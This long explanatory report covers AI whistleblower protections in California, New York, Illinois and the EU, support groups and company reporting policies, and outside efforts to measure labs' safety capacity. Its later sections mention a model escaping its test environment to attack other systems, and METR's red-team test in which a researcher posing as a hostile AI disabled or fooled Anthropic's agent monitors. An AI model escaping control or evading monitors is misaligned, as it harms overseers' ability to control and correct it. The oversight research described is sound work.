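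An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. The court can award her legal fees and can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When considering such an order, the court must take into account how the company's conduct might frighten her colleagues. State fines are much less of a threat. LawAI puts the maximum for breaking the whistleblower rules at $10,000, while a large developer can face $1 million for breaking the law's other rules.

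SB 53 does not mention employers taking back equity, the threat that had kept OpenAI's former staff quiet, though a court could treat such a move as retaliation. The San Francisco Public Press took the law's one clause on equity to mean that whistleblowers could not recover a fall in the value of their shares. The clause more naturally concerns the $1 billion threshold for property damage, which would not include investors' losses if a company's share price collapsed after an accident.

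The newspaper also reported that staff have to wait until someone has been hurt unless they are reporting a predicted catastrophe or a breach of the law. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" do require actual harm, but that term mainly defines which employees are protected. An employee in a safety role can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened. The difficulty is that she must reasonably foresee a very large catastrophe.

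### What ordinary labour law already covered

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry and role who report a violation of the law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate. Before SB 53, it was of limited use at AI companies because few safety laws applied to them.

SB 53 changed this by giving the companies legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and it must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken one of these rules can report it under the existing labour law, regardless of their job or how many people are in danger.

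For many employees, protection for reporting that a company broke its published safety framework matters more than protection for reporting catastrophic risks. Jacob Hilton worried in 2024 about a company rushing its own safety tests. An employee can now report this to the Attorney General if the company is a large developer and committed to the tests in its framework. The company could weaken the employee's position by making the framework vaguer, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

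LawAI wrote in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI was also large enough to face the heavier duties. Other companies have released much more capable models since then, so the list has probably grown.

### Two dangers under the law

Suppose a biologist at a large frontier developer tests a model due for release next month. She finds that it can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards fail in a third of her attempts. Her managers decide to release it anyway.

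Testing for such risks is her job, so she counts as a covered employee. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is on the law's list, and one release of the virus in a crowded station could seriously injure several hundred people. Her test results give her reasonable cause. She can therefore write to the Attorney General despite her confidentiality agreement. If the company dismisses her three weeks later and says it was cutting costs, the timing will help her show that the report played a part. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, such as a list of job cuts, drawn up before her report, that includes her name.

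The law protects the whistleblower's job but does not clearly give anyone the power to stop the release. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such dangers.

An engineer might fear that her company's next model could escape its test environment and break into another firm's computers, as an OpenAI model did in 2026. She is probably covered too, because she works on security and the list of risks includes both autonomous cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. But the expected harm must also be large enough. If she expects the model to shut down a hospital's systems, putting 20 patients at serious risk and costing $40 million to repair, both figures fall below the thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. The new protection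 would not help her if the company fired her for reporting that danger.

Expecting the same thing to happen at ten hospitals over a year would not help her. The total would be 200 patients and $400 million, but the law counts each incident separately. If a criminal directed the attack, it would probably fall outside the list however much damage it did, because a person would be overseeing the model.

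Her best hope is to find a broken rule. If the company skipped a containment test that its framework promises, or told the public that the model cannot escape, she can report that regardless of the number of patients. She may need a lawyer to tell her which of her worries the law protects. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage reporting, since the harm from a new model is hard to estimate in advance.

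### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reported that she had sent legislators a late amendment replacing the whole bill with text taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, and that the bill's sponsors had resisted parts of the amendment. New York relies on its existing labour law to protect whistleblowers.

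That was no great loss, because New York already protected people who reasonably believed that their employer's conduct posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person can be enough. The law also covers contractors, many of whom test models for AI companies. The engineer worried about 20 hospital patients would be much better protected in New York than in California, but she would not have SB 53's anonymous channel or its monthly updates. She would also have to work in New York, and many of the leading developers' staff work in and around San Francisco.

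Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. Staff there can already report a danger under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's practices pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

| Law | Who it protects | Dangers that break no law | Going to the press |
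| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Not covered | Not expressly protected |
| California SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Catastrophic dangers only | Not expressly protected |
| New York labour law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers | Not expressly protected |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Substantial and specific dangers | Not expressly protected |
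| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Not covered | Protected in limited circumstances |

### The European rules

The European Union chose its approach before the resignations at OpenAI and the Right to Warn letter, so the letter did not influence it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019, and the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024. Article 87 of the Act applies the directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act.

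The directive protects only reports of breaches, but these can include reports that a company ignored a serious risk, because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks. The Act also covers more models than SB 53, since it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

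It also protects many more people. Contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers can all qualify, as can relatives who might suffer retaliation through their own work. LawAI thinks covering relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Employers cannot make people sign away these rights.

The directive also protects some workers who go public. Ordinarily, a worker must first have reported the breach to the authorities, who then failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go straight to the public if she has reasonable grounds to think that the danger is imminent, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or no effective action. The directive therefore sets a deadline that the Right to Warn letter lacked, though a court may still have to decide later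 whether the authorities' action was appropriate.

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the EU Whistleblower Directive protected someone who reported a breach of the Act only if the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. On the same date, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

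The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to the company that makes a model can use it to report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, and officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox. National authorities handle most other AI systems. Bommasani and Singer's team noted that the Act also gives people a right to complain to these authorities.

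An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's channel if her company sells its model in Europe. She would probably find it much harder to challenge a dismissal in California under European law. Among staff at American companies, the directive is most useful to those who work in Dublin, Paris or elsewhere in Europe.

### What is known about their use

No fine or court ruling is publicly known to have begun with an AI employee's report under any of these laws. OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 raised the question of what SB 53 would do for staff who had spoken up. Outsiders had little other evidence, partly because journalists cannot obtain employees' reports under California's public records law. The Attorney General may, however, share the reports with the Legislature, the governor or the federal government.

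From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, since it could mean there are few dangers or few employees believe the law protects them. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The law doesn't require the department to review which employees are covered or how many people must be in danger, and Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to change the law.

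## Support for insiders and the campaign for published reporting policies

Several non-profit groups help AI employees who are unsure which concerns they can safely report. One of them, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), finds technical experts who can tell an employee whether a concern is reasonable. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign asking six AI companies to publish their internal rules for reporting concerns. OpenAI had already published its rules, and Anthropic published some of its own that December. The other four companies had not published theirs by then.

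### The groups that help

Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former tech entrepreneurs, lead AIWI, formerly called OAISIS. By its own account, AIWI was founded in early 2024, before the Right to Warn letter, which it has since quoted in its campaign. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German group that supports whistleblowers in any industry, hosts it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended that the investor Jaan Tallinn grant it $251,000. AIWI helps people work out what they have seen, then refers them to groups that have lawyers, but it does not represent anyone in court itself.

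Psst, which serves tech workers generally, tries to solve the problem that nobody wants to be the first to speak. An employee leaves her concern in an encrypted online "safe". Psst looks for other people with similar complaints and puts them in touch, so that they can go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator together. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which worked on the technology, calls the safe "a kind of information escrow". According to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, Psst's staff were still matching complaints by hand in August 2025.

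Even people who come forward may hesitate for a long time. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive, waited many months because he hoped other worried colleagues would go first. The safe could shorten such a wait, but only if a second person reports something similar.

Older groups have handled thousands of cases, though few of them know much about AI. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory for insiders, gives these figures:

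| Group | What it offers | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Accountability Project | Legal representation in the US | More than 8,000 whistleblowers in over 40 years |
| Protect | Legal advice in the UK | About 3,000 cases a year |
| The Signals Network | Legal, media and financial help | About 40 cases in a year, a third of them in tech |
| Whistleblower Aid | Lawyers for people in sensitive jobs | About half its cases in tech, including Frances Haugen's |

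Legal fees are an obstacle for whistleblowers. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* says that fighting a retaliation case commonly costs $20,000 to $200,000. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, set up a fund to pay these costs for AI safety whistleblowers in the United States. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $150,000 for LASST in 2025, a third of it conditional on donations from others. If LASST spent all of it on whistleblowers' legal fees, it could cover about seven cases at $20,000 each, or three quarters of one at $200,000.

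AIWI's *LASST* explains that the fund can't pay for rent, therapy or security. Psst and The Signals Network can, so someone who loses her job may need help from more than one group. It is unclear whether the fund is still open. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it "Inactive" in April 2026, but AIWI still listed it in July.

### From a first question to a report

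AIWI built a service for people who aren't sure they have anything to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the service through an imaginary employee, Tom, whose company does not publish the results of the tests it runs on its models. Tom thinks this may be wrong but wonders if he is overreacting, and he does not want to reveal what his company does.

1. Tom uses his own computer, never a work machine, and connects through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from. AIWI also suggests using public wifi and having a language model on his own machine disguise his writing style.
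2. He submits a question that contains no confidential information: should his lab publish its test results? He gets a login code and has to keep checking for replies, because AIWI does not store an email address for him.
3. In an anonymous call with his camera off, AIWI helps him improve the question. He now asks what should determine whether a lab publishes its results, and what leading labs have done before.
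4. Tom and AIWI choose independent researchers. They see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential, and they do not learn who asked it.
5. About three weeks later Tom has their answers and can ask follow-up questions. AIWI deletes the exchange after 21 days without activity.
6. Tom can stop there, raise the matter with his team or ask for an introduction to a lawyer. In AIWI's example he persuades his team to change its policy.

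This is a private version of the advice body that Beri and Baker wanted governments to set up. It should work well for questions about what is normal in the industry, like Tom's, but less well for an engineer who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous, because the experts can't see the test results that worry her. AIWI has not published how many people have used the service.

Talking to a lawyer can avoid this problem. Conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged, so a court could order someone to disclose them, and AIWI tells people not to describe their concern. Conversations with lawyers at Psst, LASST or The Signals Network are privileged. The engineer can show her lawyer what she has, and the lawyer can bring in a technical expert under the same protection. AIWI offers to introduce the experts who answered her first question.

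The lawyer can then help her decide whether to go to her company, a regulator or the press. Most people start with their company. In the tech cases AIWI collected, outside reports usually followed an internal report that had failed. Three quarters of the people who received SEC awards had first tried to report inside their organisation, but so had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

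The second figure sounds more alarming than it is, since most retaliation would fall on people who report internally even if doing so carried no extra risk. The difference between the two figures does suggest some extra risk, though they describe different groups of people. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives a firmer, legal reason for caution, which is that the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported to their company but not to the SEC.

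### What "Publish Your Policies" asked for

Since most people will report internally anyway, AIWI also wanted to make the companies' own channels better. It launched its campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, with the support of more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers, academics and whistleblower groups. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, sorts companies by how much they have made public:

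- **Level 0:** The company says that it has a policy and gives a contact address.
- **Level 1:** It publishes the policy, including who is protected, who investigates reports, how long this takes and when staff may go to outside authorities.
- **Level 2:** It publishes evidence of how well the policy works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left.

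AIWI demanded that companies reach at least Level 1 and wanted them to aim for Level 2. At the launch, all six companies had reached Level 0 and none had reached Level 2. Only OpenAI had published its policy; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had not.

The campaign's basic argument was that neither outsiders nor people considering a job at a company can judge a reporting channel they can't see. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025) stressed in its press release that OpenAI had published its policy only after the scandal over its exit agreements, and urged the other companies not to wait for a scandal of their own. AIWI also argued that publication would do them little harm, because a reporting policy contains no trade secrets. Companies such as Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing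 cases, so even Level 2 was fairly common in some places.

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with Koch, reported that most insiders AIWI surveyed at the leading companies did not know whether their company had a reporting policy. One told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected subtle consequences for using an official channel, but not dismissal. The campaign page does not give the number of respondents, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, publishing the policy would let nervous employees read it without asking anyone.

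AIWI's evidence that better reporting systems benefit companies is harder to interpret. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines. Reports may help companies fix problems early, but staff may also feel more able to report at companies that are already well run.

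The ratings measured only what companies had made public. AIWI said the ratings did not cover the quality of a policy, the company's culture or its past treatment of whistleblowers. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation, while one with an excellent but private policy would stay at Level 0.

Level 1 was generous even as a measure of openness. AIWI's examples of what a company should publish at that level include a statement that staff have enforceable rights and an explanation of how investigators are kept independent. AIWI found neither when it reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy, but still gave OpenAI a "Yes".

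### How the companies responded

One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal reporting channels. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch said that he had offered the company help before and after the launch, and that he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. He would not name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

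Other companies said little about their whistleblowing policies. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a wider rating of AI companies, xAI and Anthropic said they had policies that were not public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Google DeepMind gave no reason for keeping its policy private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google does have a public code of conduct that sets out where employees and contractors can take concerns and forbids retaliation. Google also gave the institute further details about its investigations and their timing.

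Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, but it covered only suspected breaches of the company's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policies for everything else remained private. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* had earlier described several routes for raising safety concerns, including an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of these rules. The new policy explained how the anonymous channel worked.

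AIWI welcomed Anthropic as the first company to publish its reporting policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems broadly fair, although SB 53 was about to require large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. The law did not require them to publish the rules for it. Anthropic also promised to monitor how well the policy was followed and to have it reviewed internally and externally, which no other leading AI company had done. It did not promise to publish the results, so it had not reached Level 2.

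OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one the following month. The Information reported the change under a headline saying that OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic. AIWI, which had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the old policy, judged that the new one at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI may have improved the policy, but it is hard to say by how much, because OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the criticisms. SB 53 probably contributed too, since the new policy refers to it and links to the Attorney General's page for whistleblowers.

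### What the policies promise

The table compares the reporting process in the Right to Warn letter's second principle with OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and AIWI's description of Anthropic's policy.

| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | The letter's second principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, with objections to business decisions handled separately | The same breaches, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Any concern about risk |
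| Who receives reports | A manager, HR, Legal or the hotline | Compliance, if ordinary discussion has not settled a safety concern | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | The board, regulators and an independent body |
| Anonymity | Anonymous hotline | Anonymous hotline | Anonymous reports through an outside firm, NAVEX | Anonymity that staff can verify |
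| External reporting | Staff may go to government agencies | Staff may go to agencies or Congress without telling OpenAI | AIWI mentions no outside recipient | Part of the process itself |
| Proof of results | None | None | Monitoring and reviews, with no promise to publish them | Not requested |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, a background page on its website, dates the company's anonymous hotline to April 2024, before the exit agreement scandal. The biggest change between the 2024 and 2026 versions of the policy was in how they treat dangers that break no rule. In 2024, an employee's objection to a product launch would have been referred to the team responsible. Under the 2026 policy, she can take it to the Compliance team instead, which may pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI noted that anyone at OpenAI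 could apparently use the anonymous channel, although SB 53 requires one only for safety staff.

The new policy still treats safety concerns more lightly than misconduct. Suppose a tester finds that managers knowingly skipped tests that OpenAI's rules require. An intentional breach counts as misconduct, so OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, assign an investigator and update her within 30 days. If she thinks the required tests are too weak to reveal a danger, her report counts as a safety concern. Compliance will ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, it can close the matter without deciding whether the tests are good enough.

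OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. AIWI praised the policy's new deadlines, but they appear only in the section on misconduct. If someone reports a safety concern anonymously, OpenAI promises to tell them when the review is over but gives no deadline. SB 53 requires monthly updates on reports made through the channel it covers, but AIWI could not find that commitment in the policy.

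OpenAI has a reasonable argument for handling safety concerns this way. Such concerns often depend on technical judgements that informed people disagree about, and the researchers working on a model usually know the most about it. But this approach helps least when an employee thinks those researchers, or the executives above them, are the problem. The policy gives her no right to appeal or to go straight to the board's safety committee.

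The Right to Warn signatories would have liked the section on outside reports more. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who report in good faith to an outside authority, including Congress, which SB 53 may not cover. But the policy lists media leaks as misconduct that colleagues should report, and only its European appendix acknowledges that the law may sometimes protect people who go public.

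OpenAI says it can't see the metadata that would identify someone who uses the hotline. Employees have to take the company's word for this, whereas the signatories wanted anonymity that employees could verify. The 2024 policy also forbade staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report, but that ban is not in the main text of the 2026 version.

### Who investigates the company

The most persistent criticism of OpenAI's original policy was that staff could report concerns to the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. Transformer called this a major conflict of interest, and AIWI put it first among seven problems likely to deter well-informed insiders. The National Whistleblower Center's general advice is to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest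 and need not tell the government what they learn.

OpenAI comes closest to an answer in a short passage headed "Why Compliance?" in its 2026 policy. There, OpenAI explains that the Compliance team runs the hotline, tracks each concern, consults experts and makes sure someone considers the matter in time. For misconduct reports, OpenAI also promises to check for conflicts of interest before choosing an investigator. The European appendix describes Compliance as an "impartial function".

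This is an improvement, but the policy does not specify who can hire or dismiss the head of Compliance, or whether that person answers to the legal department. AIWI concluded that the team's independence from Legal, HR and the executives was still unclear. It also warned that OpenAI had not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to keep its discussions of a report secret. An employee who sued over her dismissal might then be unable to see what managers had said about her.

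Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, though it doesn't involve the lawyers. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, receives reports that the company is breaking the rules he is responsible for. Complaints about his own conduct go to the president instead. But a report that the company released a model without a required test might reflect badly on him even if it didn't mention him, and it would presumably still go to him first.

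It is also unclear whether staff could enforce the promises against retaliation. Most American tech workers can be dismissed at will, and AIWI warned that the standard terms in their contracts usually override an internal policy. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers isolating someone who has raised a concern, which is close to what the insiders in AIWI's survey feared. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager could describe a quiet punishment as either. AIWI advises insiders at every company, including OpenAI, to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report internally.

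## How outsiders began to measure the labs' safety capacity

Outsiders can learn from a published reporting policy what should happen when an employee raises a concern, but not how many people at the company work on safety or how many chips they can use. A company's safety capacity consists of these resources and the authority and procedures that go with them. In 2024, outsiders who wanted to measure OpenAI's safety capacity had little evidence beyond the company's promises and what former staff told reporters. By October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company hardware and office space at Anthropic.

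### What 20% of OpenAI's computing power meant

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Because of the words "to date", the pledge did not cover any compute OpenAI bought later. OpenAI did not explain how it would spread the 20% over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

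These readings differ greatly. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year. Over four years it could do 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in all.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years | Share of all OpenAI's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
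| 5% of the July 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1%, 2%, 2% and then 15% of the July 2023 capacity | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 300 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the pledge gives the team 15 times as much computing power as the least generous. Many outsiders assumed something like the generous one. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, without mentioning the July 2023 baseline. He called this no trivial commitment for a company whose main expense was computing power. But OpenAI was growing so fast that the pledge as written could require only a fairly small share of its computing power by the fourth year.

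Kahn's six sources told Fortune that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. The company reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and all six sources said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

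This is good evidence that the team had far fewer chips than it needed, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because a team on course to receive 5% a year would also have been far below 20% after ten months. OpenAI could have made that defence, but it did not respond to Kahn. If the company had meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it would have been odd not to tell the people planning research around it.

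In August 2024, Altman restated the promise to the senators as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company, dropping the July 2023 baseline and the focus on superintelligence. These changes may have made the promise much larger, but they also made it nearly impossible to check, because only OpenAI could decide which work counted as a safety effort, and the company does not appear to have published the figures.

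### Counting the people

Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Goldman that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August 2024. The headline figure of nearly half came from this estimate. He had worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and still had friends there, but no published staff list supported his numbers. He could not explain all of the departures, but he suspected that his former colleagues, like him, thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it.

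OpenAI first gave Goldman no comment. A spokesperson then sent a statement that repeated, almost word for word, the company's answer to the Right to Warn letter. OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's figures or offer its own, though offering its own would have been the easiest way to correct him if he was badly wrong.

The count depends heavily on who is included. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the risks of future AGI, so neither figure would have included an engineer who stopped ChatGPT from writing malware. Yet Goldman noted that some of the best methods for controlling existing models had come from AGI safety researchers. It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo allowed for new recruits. If OpenAI had hired ten people to work on AGI safety that summer, it would have had 26 despite losing 14.

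Salib thought the departures were alarming in themselves. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work for someone seriously worried about AI, because it had the best models to study and immense resources. Such a person would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. He rejected the possibility that the team had simply become obsolete, because researchers as talented as Sutskever and Leike could have moved to other prestigious jobs at OpenAI.

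That argument fits Leike well, since he gave much the same explanation himself, but it fits John Schulman poorly. When Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to it. Perhaps he was being polite, but Kokotajlo's tally does not separate people who left in protest from people who left for a job they preferred.

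OpenAI later closed at least two more teams that did related work. In October 2024, as Miles Brundage left, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team. That team's leader, Joshua Achiam, who had argued against the Right to Warn letter, became the company's "chief futurist", and OpenAI moved the other members to different parts of the company.

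OpenAI's reorganisations made its safety capacity harder to measure. Outsiders can count a team's members, ask who leads it and notice when it disappears. Once those members have moved to six other groups, outsiders can hardly tell whether they are working on safety or on the next product launch. The reorganisations may still have been sensible, and closing a team does not necessarily reduce the work, as OpenAI argued in 2024.

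### Scorecards from public documents

Other outsiders tried to compare companies more systematically. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, went online at the end of April 2024, about two weeks before Sutskever and Leike resigned. It lists things an AI company could do to make a catastrophe less likely, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or protecting them from theft. Stein-Perlman grouped these actions into categories, gave each company points for what it had done, and combined the points into a percentage, with more important categories counting for more. Anthropic scored highest, with well under half of the available points.

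The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index in December 2024. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and send AI companies a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in several areas, and the institute averages the grades. In 2025 the areas were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

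| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D− |

OpenAI's rise from D+ to C+ in a year may not reflect better safety work, because the institute changed its indicators between editions and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The overall grades also don't show how companies did on existential safety, the category closest to the Superalignment team's work, which covers their plans for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. No company got better than a D in that category in either 2025 edition.

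In June 2025 two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, an online archive of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It draws on leaked documents, court papers, press reports and statements by former staff, and gives no scores. It is useful for looking up what happened in 2024, but as a measure of safety capacity it is biased, because a company with fewer leaks would have a thinner file even if it behaved worse.

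All three depend on what companies or their former staff make public. A company with ten good safety researchers that publishes a polished account of its procedures would probably get a better grade than one with 100 that publishes almost nothing. The questionnaire helps only a little, because companies can decline to answer and the graders have no way to check the answers they get.

### What an inspector could check

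By May 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find any. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outsiders often could not tell whether companies followed their frameworks, and neither could many of the companies' own directors and employees. The researchers proposed that companies let an independent organisation check.

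Such a compliance review checks only whether a company does what its framework promises, so a company that promised a single useless test and ran it would pass. Judging whether the promises would be enough to keep people safe requires a separate review, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

Reviewers can look at four kinds of evidence. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how it carries out those intentions. Operational information, from staff interviews and outside inquiries, shows what people actually do, and technical information comes from access to code and monitoring systems. If someone had reviewed the 20% pledge this way in early 2024, the organisation chart would have looked excellent, with two senior leaders in charge of a dedicated team. But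 the quarterly computing budgets would have shown the shortage, and interviews would have uncovered the refused requests for flex capacity.

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, so a review can also give nervous employees an approved way to speak up. Homewood and colleagues warn that other employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer.

Companies have some reason to fear letting outside reviewers in. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon's cloud business noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One. The total is low for a 20-year period, but a single leak could do an AI company great harm. Homewood and colleagues recommend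 vetting reviewers as carefully as new employees and logging every file they open.

### How METR got inside

METR's access grew in steps. In 2025 it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR was still relying on OpenAI's word for those answers.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its own models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". As an outside reviewer, METR read an unredacted copy and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. One of the two internal reviewers was Daniel Ziegler, who had signed the Right to Warn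 letter.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents they used internally. AI companies watch such agents for misbehaviour partly with automated monitors. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by playing a hostile AI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the researcher had disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Someone compiling a scorecard could have recorded that Anthropic had monitors but could not have recorded that a person could get round them.

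Anthropic also had to answer METR's criticism of the written arguments in its February 2026 risk report. After reviewing the report's section on automated research, METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to change the public version.

### METR's October review

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and tried to argue for safety through a chain of claims that readers could challenge one at a time. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known faults was low. It also claimed that severe undetected faults were very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally, and that its safeguards would probably stop a model that tried to cause a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was low.

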